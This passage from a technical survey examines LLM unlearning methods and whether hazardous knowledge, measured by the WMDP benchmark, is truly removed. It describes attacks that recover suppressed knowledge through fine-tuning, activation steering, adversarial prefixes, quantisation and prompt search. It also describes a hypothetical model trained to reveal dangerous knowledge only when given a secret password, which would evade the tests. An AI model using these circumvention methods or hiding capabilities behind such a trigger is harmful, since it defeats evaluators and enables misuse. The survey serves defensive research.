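where h(t) is the activation of the model at the chosen layer for token t, h_frozen(t) is the frozen copy's activation for the same token, c sets how long the target vector is, and α is the weight on retention. The double bars denote the length of a vector. The first term drives activations on dangerous text towards one arbitrary point, and the second keeps activations on ordinary text where they were.

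Suppose an activation had three numbers instead of several thousand. Let u be (2/3, 1/3, 2/3) and c be 6, so that the target is (4, 2, 4). If a token from a virology paper produces the activation (1, −1, 2), its differences from the target are −3, −3 and −2, and the forget loss is 9 + 9 + 4 = 22. The gradient with respect to the activation is twice those differences, (−6, −6, −4). Moving the activation against the gradient with a step size of 0.1 gives (1.6, −0.4, 2.4), and the forget loss falls to 14.08. RMU moves the activation indirectly, by adjusting the weights that produce it.

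Those weights also process harmless text. Suppose a token from Wikipedia has the activation (2, 0, 1) in the frozen copy and (2.1, 0.1, 1) in the updated model. The retain loss is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, far less than 14.08. But Li and colleagues set α to 1,200 for Zephyr-7B, which raises the weighted retain loss to 24, so the next update will mostly restore the Wikipedia activation. Over a few hundred batches, training favours changes that alter activations a lot on virology text and very little on Wikipedia text.

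Li and colleagues changed only the MLP weights of three adjacent layers, ending at layer 7 in Zephyr-7B and at layer 15 in Yi-34B. According to them, the method works because later layers have difficulty processing activations of unusual size. An earlier version steered activations towards those of a novice in the subject. They found that the size of the activations mattered but the direction did not, so they replaced the novice direction with a random one.

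### The WMDP benchmark

Li and colleagues built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark to measure whether such methods work. It contains 3,668 four-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

The questions stand in for knowledge that would be too dangerous to publish. They cover material that leads up to the dangerous knowledge, lies close to it, or forms one component of it. A model that does badly on them probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a high score doesn't show that a model can combine the facts into a working plan. To check whether the public questions are a good proxy, Li and colleagues tested Zephyr-7B on 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive. Its accuracy on these was similar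 to its accuracy on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning.

They applied RMU to biology and cybersecurity but not to chemistry, because they were unsure that the safety benefit would justify the loss of general ability. They measured general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects, and fluency with MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10. Random guessing scores 25% on the multiple-choice tests.

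| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% | 8.30 → 8.17 |

The older methods tested on Zephyr-7B did much worse. LLMU, which relies on gradient ascent, lowered the biology score only to 59.5%, while MMLU fell to 44.7% and MT-Bench to 1.00.

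Li and colleagues did not train on the test questions, but their biology forget set included the papers the question writers used. The scores may therefore overstate how well RMU removes access to facts that the forget set does not mention.

### Forgetting and retained ability

Overall MMLU scores fell only slightly, but scores on subjects close to the forgotten ones fell much more. Zephyr-7B dropped from 52.4% to 25.9% on MMLU's virology questions, about what guessing would give, and from 65.0% to 45.0% on computer security. Yi-34B fell from 84% to 46% on computer security. More distant subjects were less affected, with Zephyr losing about five points on college biology and one on college computer science. MMLU uses ordinary exam questions, so RMU had also cut off introductory knowledge that students and defenders use. Li and colleagues suggest giving approved researchers and security professionals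 the original model.

Li and colleagues used Wikipedia articles as the retain set, but these contain too little virology for RMU to separate harmless knowledge from harmful. They had also collected retain sets from general biology papers and programming material, but found that RMU worked better when the retain text was unlike the forget text. Training on related text, which could protect harmless virology, tended to bring the unlearned knowledge back.

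Recent methods try to reduce this conflict by changing how the forget and retain gradients combine. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats retention as the main objective and forgetting as the secondary one. Its methods compute the two gradients separately and check whether they conflict. For example, if a model has two parameters, the retain gradient might be (1, 0) and the forget gradient (−1, 1). Adding them gives (0, 1), so the forget gradient cancels the retain gradient. An established technique, PCGrad, removes the part of the forget gradient that opposes the retain gradient before adding them. This leaves a forget gradient of (0, 1) and a sum of (1, 1). The paper adapts PCGrad and adds a new method, SAGO, which compares the signs of the two gradients parameter by parameter.

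The tests on the biology part of WMDP combined SimNPO with ordinary training on the retain set. Adding the two gradients preserved 44.6% of the original model's MMLU performance, while PCGrad preserved 94.0% and SAGO 96.0%, with comparable forgetting. Most of the gain therefore came from PCGrad, the older technique. A second gradient requires extra computation and memory, and the tests covered only two benchmarks.

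*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) presents UUE, a method that uses a null-space projection to restrict updates to directions that have no effect on chosen inputs. If a weight change ΔW satisfies ΔW·h = 0 for an activation h, the layer's output for h stays the same. UUE reached lower WMDP scores than RMU on Phi-1.5B and Zephyr-7B, with slightly higher MMLU scores. Both UUE and SAGO look like progress in preserving general ability, but their forgetting results come from the same kind of test that RMU passes, and a low score on that test does not establish that the knowledge is gone.

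### Why a score near chance is not enough

Li and colleagues took the model's answer to each WMDP question to be the letter (A, B, C or D) to which it gave the highest probability. A score near 25% means that this method finds the right answer about as often as chance. Suppressing the knowledge would produce such a score as readily as removing it, and so would a model that always answers "A".

RMU plausibly suppresses knowledge rather than removing it. The method edits only three layers, and Hochman and colleagues' work on factual recall suggests that models often have more than one set of layers that can supply a fact. Li and colleagues concede that RMU perhaps "obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". Their unlearned Yi-34B produced gibberish on dangerous prompts, which also suggests suppression, because a model that had never been trained on the subject would be expected to write fluent,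 mistaken answers. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) lists such gibberish among the known problems of methods that steer activations.

Li and colleagues found evidence that RMU does more than mask the answer. They trained linear probes on the activations at every layer, using half of the WMDP questions, and the probes did only slightly better than chance on the other half. This makes it unlikely that the model computes the answer internally but doesn't output it. But probes read only activations, which RMU scrambles on dangerous text, so they would miss a fact that is still stored in the weights of later layers if the scrambled activations never trigger it.

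Li and colleagues fine-tuned an unlearned model on the cybersecurity forget set, and its WMDP score recovered, so they do not claim that RMU protects open-weight models. They designed it for models that stay on the developer's servers, where the developer can apply unlearning after any customer fine-tunes the model and before serving it.

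## How to test whether knowledge is gone, and what the tests found

The recovery that Li and colleagues saw after fine-tuning on the forget set is ambiguous, because that set contains the knowledge being tested. The model may have recovered knowledge that was still in its weights, or it may have relearned it from that set. To tell the two apart, a tester has to retrain the model on text that cannot teach it the answers to the test questions.

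### The retraining test

Deeb and Roger built such a test around a strict definition of removal for a single fact. The World Health Organization began in 1948. Had it begun in 1949, the training documents would have said so, and training would have produced slightly different weights. Unlearning removes the fact only if the weights it leaves behind would be the same in both cases, apart from the randomness of training. In symbols,

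I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where θ stands for the weights after training, U(θ) for the weights after unlearning and Y for the true answer. I is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition suits only facts that nobody could guess. A model that had lost the founding date could still rule out the Middle Ages.

Nobody can calculate this quantity directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by attacking the model:

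1. The tester collects facts that the model knows and that reveal nothing about one another. The year in which Pac-Man came out, for example, is no help with the year in which Juan Carlos I became king of Spain.
2. The tester splits the facts at random into a large set T and a small set V.
3. The developer unlearns both sets.
4. The tester fine-tunes the unlearned model on T, with the correct answers.
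5. The tester measures the model's accuracy on V.

If unlearning only suppressed the facts, it probably suppressed T and V in the same way, so retraining the model to answer T should also restore its accuracy on V. If unlearning removed the facts, accuracy on V should stay near chance, because T contains no information about V. So if accuracy on V rises, the facts were still in the weights. If it stays low, that is weaker evidence that they were removed, since a different attack might recover them. Deeb and Roger therefore define a good unlearning method as one that withstands the best attack anyone can find, and they propose retraining on T as one such attack.

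They ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts in T and 157 in V, on four datasets.

| Dataset | What it contains | Where the model learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Major events of the 20th century and their dates | Pretraining |
| MMLU | Exam questions, sorted into subject groups that overlap little | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | 785 of the 3,260 WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity | Pretraining |
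| Random Birthdays | Invented names with random years of birth | Fine-tuning, just before the test |

Deeb and Roger filtered WMDP to remove questions that rely on the same information as other questions or that test a skill instead of a fact. They deliberately made the filter aggressive, and most of the questions it removed had neither problem.

Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient difference (gradient ascent with a retain term), and training the model on sentences that state wrong answers. All three used plain sentences for unlearning, while the retraining and the final test used multiple-choice questions, so a method could not do well just by disrupting one format. They also excluded settings that reduced the model's accuracy on the retain set by more than 5%.

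On all three datasets of pretrained facts, retraining on T brought accuracy on V close to its original level. Deeb and Roger report a *recovery rate*, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy on V after the same retraining. It was at least 88% for every method. A rate of 88% means that somewhat less than 88% of the knowledge came back, because guessing earns 25% on a four-choice test. If the original model scored 60%, a model that had lost all the knowledge would still have a recovery rate of 42%, and a rate of 88% would mean that about four-fifths of the accuracy above chance had returned.

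Deeb and Roger found that the model still recovered most of the forgotten dates in the Years dataset after retraining, even after they increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%.

They also checked that the test could detect facts they knew were hidden. They taught a model random birthdays while keeping the second half of its layers fixed, then unlearned some of the birthdays while keeping the first half fixed. The first half did not change during unlearning, so it still held the birthdays. After unlearning, accuracy was 35% on the unlearned birthdays and 82% on the others. Retraining on T raised accuracy on the unlearned birthdays back to 83%.

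### The birthday correction

In the original 2024 version of their paper, Deeb and Roger had also recovered the random birthdays, so all four datasets gave the same result. A reviewer for the ICLR conference then asked about duplicate names, and the dataset did contain some by mistake, with different birthdays. Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates and reran the experiments.

The result changed for two of the three methods. The recovery rate for birthdays was below 35% after gradient difference or training on wrong answers, but it remained high after RMU. The results on the three datasets of pretrained facts stayed the same.

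A recovery rate below 35% is about what full removal would give. As a control, Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never seen the birthdays, and its best score on V was 31.2%. Its recovery rate would be at least that high, because the rate is that score divided by an accuracy that cannot exceed 100%. So two simple methods either removed the birthdays from the weights or hid them from this attack.

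Unlike the other facts, the birthdays were made up, and the model learned them by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning explains the different result, since earlier research had found that it makes fairly superficial changes, which later training can easily reverse. The randomness could also matter. A model might memorise unconnected facts separately, which would make them easier to erase and leave no shared structure through which retraining on T could recover V. Roger considers this plausible, but points out that the dates of historical events are nearly as unconnected. If this were the cause, he would expect recovery on the Years dataset to fall between the birthdays and the rest, but it recovered about as well as WMDP and MMLU. Because only one dataset was fine-tuned, neither explanation is well established.

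Either way, the correction weakens the evidence from benchmarks that teach a model invented facts and then ask it to forget them. TOFU, on which NPO had its best results, is one of these benchmarks. A model learns about TOFU's fictional authors in a short round of fine-tuning, but it learns virology from a very large number of documents in pretraining. A method could undo the fine-tuning and barely affect what the model learned in pretraining. Deeb and Roger therefore recommend testing unlearning on pretrained information.

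Tests on TOFU can also err in the other direction. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictional authors. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which came out before TOFU and could not have known the answers, on between 100 and 500 of the questions. Its accuracy on questions it had not seen rose significantly, so the questions must share patterns that help a model guess. A retraining test on TOFU could therefore seem to show that knowledge came back when the model never had it, which is why the 31.2% control on the birthdays matters.

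### Recovery from a few examples, or none

Deeb and Roger's attack uses hundreds of facts from the forgotten subject. Other researchers have recovered knowledge with far less.

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, compared unlearning with refusal training. They used the published RMU version of Zephyr-7B and trained two more versions, one with NPO and one with DPO. The DPO version learned to refuse questions on the WMDP subjects. All three scored a little above chance on the WMDP biology questions, where the original model scored 64.4%. They then measured how much of the score someone with access to the weights could restore.

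| What the tester used | RMU | NPO | Refusal training (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The questions alone | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Ten retain-set examples, for fine-tuning | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Five forget-set examples, for fine-tuning | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Changes to the activations but not the weights | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| One fixed text placed before every question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
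| Deletion of 0.9% to 2.4% of the weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |

Ten passages cannot contain the answers to 1,273 questions, so most of the recovered score must come from knowledge the model still had. Łucki and colleagues call these examples unrelated. The retain set does exclude the forgotten material, but it covers general biology, so the text is still somewhat related to the subject. Li and colleagues had already noticed that training on related text tended to bring back unlearned knowledge. With 1,000 retain-set examples, all three models recovered fully.

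The test that changed activations gives the clearest evidence of suppression, because the model matched its original score while its weights stayed as RMU had left them.

Every one of these attacks recovered more knowledge from the RMU model than from the refusal-trained DPO model, even though RMU is meant to offer stronger protection than refusal training. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the DPO model had lost more general ability (49.7% on MMLU, against 57.1% for RMU), and a damaged model may have less to recover. The same caveat applies to NPO, which resisted the attacks best but scored only 52.1% on MMLU. Łucki and colleagues still interpret its resistance as a sign that it removes knowledge more deeply.

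Placing some of the texts before the question made the RMU model stop producing gibberish and converse about the forgotten subject, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. The texts that restored the highest multiple-choice scores did not always restore the ability to converse.

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tested an attacker with fewer resources, who has only the unlearned model, or access to a service for fine-tuning it, and some text that does not answer the test questions. In one experiment they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the Harry Potter novels and related material, then made it unlearn them. When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model answered "Emily". They then fine-tuned it on excerpts from the books, leaving out every sentence that contained "Hermione" or "Granger", and it answered "Hermione Granger"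 again.

A similar experiment recovered the titles of books by TOFU's fictional authors. In both experiments, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, and less often after more unlearning. Deeb and Roger's corrected birthday result fits this pattern, since more thorough unlearning seems to erase some facts that a model has learned by fine-tuning.

Hu and colleagues also tested the biology and cybersecurity subjects in WMDP. They had a GPT model write background paragraphs from public articles on the general topics of 15 questions, and checked that no paragraph answered a test question. After fine-tuning on this kind of text, unlearned models produced harmful answers again. GPT-4 graded those answers for relevance to the question, which is a looser standard than correctness.

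An attacker can sometimes recover unlearned knowledge without any data, by *quantising* the model, which means rounding its weights to fewer bits so that it needs less memory. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports that, among methods that try to protect general ability, unlearned models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. Rounding cannot add knowledge, so the recovered knowledge must still have been in the weights. Many people quantise models before running them, so an ordinary user could undo the unlearning by accident. Gradient ascent without a retain term seemed to survive rounding, but only because it had destroyed the model's general ability.

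### Prompts, tampering and the results of 2026

Most of these tests assume an attacker who can alter the model, but they can also help evaluate models that outsiders can only prompt. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues attacked models that had undergone unlearning or safety training, both with prompts and by tampering with the weights or activations. The success of some tampering attacks correlated with the success of held-out prompt attacks. Citing this work, Feng and colleagues add that fine-tuning attacks tend to extract at least as much as prompts can. A developer can therefore use tampering to estimate how a hosted model would fare against prompts that nobody has written yet.

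Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *REBEL*, are more doubtful about that prediction. They found that neither ordinary forgetting scores nor the speed of relearning predicted well how much their attack would recover. The attacker sees only the model's responses and searches through up to 4,220 prompts per question. On 100 biology questions from WMDP, leakage rose from 32% to 93% for a version of Llama 3 8B trained to say "I don't know", from 25% to 60% for NPO, and from 22% to 33% for SimNPO. On TOFU, SimNPO leaked the most, rising from 2% to 60%.

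The 93% is probably an upper bound. The search uses the correct answer, which a real attacker would not have, to guide its prompts, and on multiple-choice questions it also uses the probability the model gives each option. With thousands of attempts, it might eventually find a prompt that makes a model without the knowledge favour the right letter. The low result for SimNPO shows that the search cannot produce correct answers from every model, but it may still overstate how much a model knows.

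*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) repeated Deeb and Roger's test on Llama 3.1 8B. The original model scored 57.6% on the WMDP cybersecurity questions. RMU lowered this to 28.7%, and retraining on T raised it to 54.6%, restoring about nine-tenths of the original accuracy above chance. On the biology questions, retraining raised the score from 26.7% to 49.8%, compared with 64.0% originally. Recovery was less complete, but RMU had also reduced the model's MMLU score from 65.1% to 45.5%, so general damage to the model may explain part of the shortfall.

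RMU still fails this test in 2026, but not every method does. One that combines three techniques did much better on cybersecurity. Its score rose only from 25.9% to 31.6% after retraining, which recovered about a fifth of the original accuracy above chance. Its MMLU score was 64.7%.

Such results are hard to compare because researchers choose different attacks and settings. *TamperBench* (2026) tries to fix this with a shared toolkit of attacks, defences and evaluation rules. It measures whether a tampered model complies with harmful requests and how much general ability it keeps. Those are useful measures of safety, but testing whether particular facts have left the weights would still require something like the split between T and V.

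### Where the tests can mislead

Some attacks may add knowledge while trying to reveal it. Feng and colleagues illustrate this with the fixed text that Łucki and colleagues placed before each question. The text is 100 tokens long, chosen from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so it can carry up to

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

Specifying the correct option for 55% of roughly 1,300 four-choice questions takes

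1,300 × 2 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

Łucki and colleagues fitted the text to six questions, and it is hard to see how the answers to more than a thousand others could have got into it except through the model. The text does, in principle, have enough room to contain them.

To support their argument, Feng and colleagues overfitted a small Llama model to the WMDP biology questions, then used it and seven of the questions to find a text of this kind. When they placed the text before questions to the original model, before it was overfitted, accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this to mean that the text injected knowledge. But the original model already knew some biology from pretraining, so the text may only have helped it use what it knew.

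Feng and colleagues' finding about answer formats is harder to dismiss. The added text raised the RMU model's accuracy to 53.9% when they scored the letter it considered most probable, but accuracy was 26.3% when they scored the answers it wrote out. After fine-tuning attacks, scores based on the probability of each answer's full text also recovered less than scores based on letters, especially for NPO. The low written score does not show that the knowledge is gone, because a model needs information from somewhere to pick the right letter half the time, but it does show that a multiple-choice result can overstate how much usable help an attacker would get. They recommend that testers report results in several formats and limit how much information an attack may add.

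Fast recovery might also be misleading because even perfect removal could leave a hole in the shape of the missing knowledge. If someone removed everything about Harry Potter from a model, a little related text might be enough to restore the rest, and the method would fail the test despite having worked. Roger doubts that this makes the test too strict, because a developer would have little reason to trust that a malicious user or a misaligned model could not fill the hole too. He gives the example of a model in which every fact about a subject has become its opposite. Anyone who noticed the pattern could recover the truth by reversing the answers.

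For independent facts, the definition of removal gives another reply to this objection. If retraining on the date of Pac-Man's release lets a model recall when Juan Carlos became king, the second date must have still been in the weights, because T did not supply it. This is true even if the model inferred the date from the pattern of what unlearning removed, since that pattern would have to encode the date. The objection is stronger when the facts depend on one another, as they do in a novel or a science, because some of V can then be inferred from T.

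The opposite mistake would be more dangerous. A developer could make a model so hard to fine-tune that training on T changes nothing, and it would pass the test with all its knowledge intact. Deeb and Roger examined one such method, RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful content. After they tried many learning rates and training lengths, the model became as accurate as the original did after the same fine-tuning. Another method, TAR, resists some fine-tuning but fails against a common form that trains only a small set of added parameters. Roger thinks no method will withstand an attacker with full access and decent resources, and his view that the test is informative depends on this.

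If he is wrong, the test could seriously mislead. A developer, or an attacker inside the company, might train a model to answer questions about a dangerous subject only when the prompt contains a secret password. Fine-tuning should normally make the model answer without the password. But if the model resisted fine-tuning, nobody without the password could bring out the knowledge, and testers would wrongly conclude that it was gone. Xiao and colleagues' low score raises a milder version of this question, since retraining on T cannot show whether their method removed the facts or only made them harder to relearn.

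Deeb and Roger acknowledge that a method could also pass their test by hiding each fact in a different part of the network, so that recovering T would not help recover V. And the test applies only to facts that a tester can separate cleanly. Many dangerous abilities are skills, such as writing code, which are hard to divide into parts that reveal nothing about one another.

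## Why unlearned knowledge comes back, and attempts to prevent it

Retraining a model on some forgotten facts also brings back others, so unlearning probably makes a change shared by all of these facts, which fine-tuning reverses. Several groups have tried to identify that change, because understanding it might help developers make unlearning last.

### A single inhibitor

Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, propose that unlearning adds an "inhibitor", a single mechanism that suppresses the model's usual response to anything on the forgotten subject. Fine-tuning on any part of the subject removes the inhibitor, and the rest of the knowledge returns. This would make unlearning resemble refusal, which Arditi and colleagues could switch off by erasing one direction in a model's activations.

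Qian and colleagues first looked for the effect in a model simple enough to inspect. It used a grid of 144 overlapping detectors to distinguish points in certain clusters on a plane from random background points. They divided the clusters into groups A, B and R, then trained the model to treat A and B as background while still recognising R. Accuracy on A fell from 100% to 2%. Retraining the model to recognise B, with no examples from A, brought accuracy on A back to 93%. Recovery was much weaker when the groups occupied separate parts of the plane, so that fewer detectors responded to more than one group.

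In this toy model, the inhibitor is visible as a patch of lowered weights that covers both groups. Qian and colleagues do not locate an equivalent patch in a large language model. Their evidence there is indirect and comes from a method, described below, that should produce several inhibitors if the hypothesis is right.

### Changes in the dominant directions

Xiao and colleagues repeated Deeb and Roger's test on Llama 3.1 8B and looked for the common change in the model's activations. They recorded the vectors each MLP wrote into the residual stream on the forget set, then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which those vectors varied most. Each vector had 4,096 numbers, but a few directions accounted for most of the variation. They call these directions the dominant components and the rest the minor components.

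They then measured how far unlearning moved the activations along each direction, and how much of that movement retraining reversed:

recovery ratio = (h_u − h_r) / (h_u − h_o)

Here h_o is the position along the direction before unlearning, h_u the position after unlearning, and h_r the position after retraining. If an activation starts at 10, drops to 2 and returns to 9, the ratio is 7/8, or 0.875.

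Gradient ascent moved the activations mainly along the dominant components, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that movement. It reversed much less of the movement along the minor components. The same pattern appeared with NPO and RMU, and with forget sets of different sizes.

Xiao and colleagues explain this by what the directions represent. Dominant components carry what passages on a subject have in common, so every passage in the retraining data pushes the activations the same way along them. Minor components carry details specific to one passage, and there the pushes from different passages largely cancel out. From a simplified model of training they derive

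recovery ratio ≈ 1 − exp(−c σ² T)

where σ² is the variance of the activations along the direction, T the number of retraining steps and c a positive constant. Suppose c σ² is 0.1 for a dominant component and 0.001 for a minor one. After 50 steps, retraining has reversed about 99% of the change in the dominant component and 5% of the change in the minor one.

The derivation treats the network as linear near its starting point, so it explains the pattern better than it predicts any particular number. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* criticises a similar approximation in a different family of unlearning methods, which estimate how each training document shaped the parameters. The formula also implies that an attacker who trained for 5,000 steps would reverse 99% of the minor change. Xiao and colleagues argue that this would not happen in practice, because of the cancelling, but their argument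 depends on the attacker's data having little in common with the forgotten facts at that level of detail.

The two accounts are compatible, because an inhibitor that responds to all text on a subject would presumably act along directions common to that text.

### Routers that avoid the knowledge

Many leading models are mixtures of experts, which have an additional weakness. Each layer contains many separate feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to the few experts it scores highest. Training can therefore lower the model's accuracy on a subject either by changing the experts that hold the knowledge or by changing the router so that it picks different experts.

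Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *GRIP* that standard unlearning methods rely heavily on the router. They measured *routing stability*, which is the number of experts the router chose both before and after unlearning, divided by the total number of different experts it chose before or after. If it chose experts 1 to 4 before and 3 to 6 afterwards, the stability is 2/6, or 0.33. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, four methods including NPO and RMU reduced stability to between 0.21 and 0.45 on the WMDP cybersecurity task. Changes in early layers also altered the input to later routers, so the disruption spread and damaged the model's other abilities.

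To see whether the bypassed experts still held the knowledge, Zhu and colleagues overrode the router and sent questions through high-scoring experts that it had not chosen. Accuracy on the cybersecurity questions rose from 26%, about chance, to 37%. The experts may hold more knowledge than this test recovered, because forcing a model to use experts its router did not choose may impair it in other ways.

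GRIP tries to block the shortcut by limiting how unlearning can change the router. For each passage in the retain set, the scores of the experts the router chose must stay the same. An unchosen expert's score may rise, but not enough to displace a chosen one. For example, if the lowest chosen expert has a score of 4.2 and an unchosen one has 3.0, the unchosen expert's score can rise by just under 1.2. A faster version runs unlearning without these limits, then corrects the router once at the end. It takes about 1.2 times as long as ordinary unlearning.

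After RMU, accuracy on the retain set was 65% with the limits and 35% without them. Forcing the model through unchosen experts raised accuracy only from 24% to 27%. Zhu and colleagues describe this as a cut in recovered knowledge from 61% to 3%, but the accuracies they report rose by 11 percentage points without the limits and 3 with them, a much smaller difference.

GRIP constrains the router only on the retain set, so the router can still send dangerous text to different experts. The forcing test is the main evidence that it mostly does not. Zhu and colleagues' main experiments did not include a fine-tuning attack, and the experts may still hold the knowledge in a suppressed form, which fine-tuning restores in ordinary models.

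### Training against simulated fine-tuning

A developer who expects attackers to fine-tune a model can try to prepare the model for it. TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this with meta-learning, a technique that trains a model according to how it will respond to further training. Ordinary unlearning raises the forget-set loss of the model as it stands. TAR raises the loss that the model would have after an attack. In outline, its objective is

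L = L_R(θ) − λ · L_F(attack(θ))

where L_R is the retain loss, L_F the forget loss and attack(θ) the parameters that result when a simulated attacker fine-tunes the model for some number of steps. At each round, training copies the model, runs the simulated attack on the copy, checks how much the copy has recovered, and adjusts the original so that the next attack will recover less.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) write in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that TAR's developers reported it held against most of the attacks they tried, but a few attacks recovered the knowledge completely. Deeb and Roger noted that one attack that works is to fine-tune only a small set of added parameters. Lee and colleagues expected TAR to fail in their own tests too, but they could not test it because they found no settings that preserved enough of the model's general ability.

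This pattern of success and failure is what one would expect from TAR's objective. TAR prepares the model for the attacks its developers simulate, but once the model is public, an attacker can choose the data, learning rate, number of steps and which parameters to train. Even if most attackers choose badly, one successful configuration is enough, because others can copy it.

RepNoise showed a similar weakness. Lee and colleagues found it fairly resistant to some attacks, but much more vulnerable when they slightly shrank all the model's weights and added a little noise before fine-tuning it. A defence's success against the attacks its designers had in mind is therefore at best an upper limit on its robustness. Qian and colleagues, citing tests by Che and colleagues, conclude that no defence proposed by then, including TAR and RepNoise, had consistently withstood relearning.

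### Looking for flat ground

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) avoids committing to a particular attack. It prepares the model for any small change in its weights. Instead of minimising the unlearning loss L at the current parameters, it minimises the worst loss nearby:

minimise over θ the largest value of L(θ + δ), for any δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ

Here δ is a change to the parameters and ρ sets how large a change to consider. In practice, each update moves the parameters a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, then returns to the starting point and applies that gradient. Over many updates, this leads to a region where the loss is flat, so a small change in any direction should not undo the forgetting.

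Fan and colleagues proposed using SAM for unlearning in 2025, both alone and with NPO. Xiao and colleagues tested on Llama 3.1 8B whether the combination withstands retraining. The original model scored 57.6% on the cybersecurity questions. Ordinary NPO lowered its accuracy to 23.9%, and retraining raised it to 57.1%. NPO with SAM lowered accuracy to 27.7%, and retraining raised it to 57.7%, so accuracy returned to about its original level in both cases. SAM helped a little on biology, where retraining restored accuracy to 61.9% instead of 66.7%, and hardly at all on the Years dataset.

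This may be because fine-tuning can move the weights much further than the small distance ρ that SAM guards against. In Lee and colleagues' tests, SAM's protection also weakened considerably with longer attacks. But SAM did better with other unlearning methods, and in one of Xiao and colleagues' comparisons it beat the method they proposed.

### Unlearning in layers

Qian and colleagues designed Layered Unlearning to replace the single inhibitor with several. The developer splits the forget set into parts, say A, B and C, and unlearns them in stages:

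1. Unlearn A while training the model to keep B, C and the retain set.
2. Unlearn A and B while keeping C and the retain set.
3. Unlearn A, B and C while keeping the retain set.

The first stage requires an inhibitor that suppresses A but not B or C. An attacker who later retrains the model on C will remove the last stage's inhibitor, but the first stage's inhibitor should still suppress A. The protection should work in only one direction, because every inhibitor covers A and retraining on A would remove them all.

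The toy model behaved as predicted. After staged unlearning of A and then B, retraining on B restored accuracy on A to only 30%, compared with 93% after ordinary unlearning, but retraining on A restored accuracy on B to 96%. In a one-layer transformer trained on a three-token language, staged unlearning limited recovery in both directions. Copying its attention weights into a model that had gone through ordinary unlearning gave that model nearly the same resistance, so in this case the protection seems to come from the attention heads.

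Qian and colleagues then split the WMDP questions at random into three parts and applied staged versions of RMU and SimNPO to Zephyr-7B. They retrained the unlearned models on some parts, using either the questions or raw text from the forget set, and tested them on questions from the remaining parts. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Retrained on | Tested on | Retraining data | RMU | Layered RMU | SimNPO | Layered SimNPO |
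|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | Questions | 43% | 26% | 52% | 42% |
| C | A | Raw text | 50% | 36% | 55% | 47% |
| A | C | Questions | 45% | 50% | 50% | 41% |
| A | C | Raw text | 49% | 54% | 54% | 40% |

Layered RMU gave the predicted one-way protection. When the attacker retrained on questions from C, accuracy on A stayed near chance, but when the attacker retrained on A, the layered model recovered slightly more than the ordinary one. Accuracy with layered SimNPO stayed well above chance, but the model recovered less than with ordinary SimNPO in every comparison, in both directions and with both kinds of data.

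When the attacker retrained a model protected by layered RMU on the later parts and tested it on the earlier ones, raw text recovered an average of 10 percentage points more than questions did. The gap was about half as large with ordinary RMU, which both attacks defeat. Qian and colleagues had first tuned their defence against question-based retraining, the attack Deeb and Roger had used, and noticed the advantage of raw text only after that attack had stopped working well.

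The one-way protection also depends on what material an attacker can get. Because Qian and colleagues split the questions at random, an attacker who gathered public text on the subject would probably have material related to all three parts, including A, which unlocks the rest. A developer might get better protection by putting the facts that are hardest to find elsewhere into A, but they did not test such a split.

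The method also takes a lot of compute and is hard to tune. The model must learn to distinguish every pair of parts, and the number of pairs grows from three with three parts to 45 with ten. Qian and colleagues accepted models that lost up to 10% of their accuracy on the retain set. They did not test fine-tuning on unrelated data, which Łucki and colleagues had found could restore much of what RMU suppressed.

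### Moving the change into minor components

Xiao and colleagues' own method, minor component unlearning (MCU), follows from their account of recovery. Before computing the unlearning loss, it removes the dominant components from the activation:

P(h) = h − Σ ⟨h, v_k⟩ v_k

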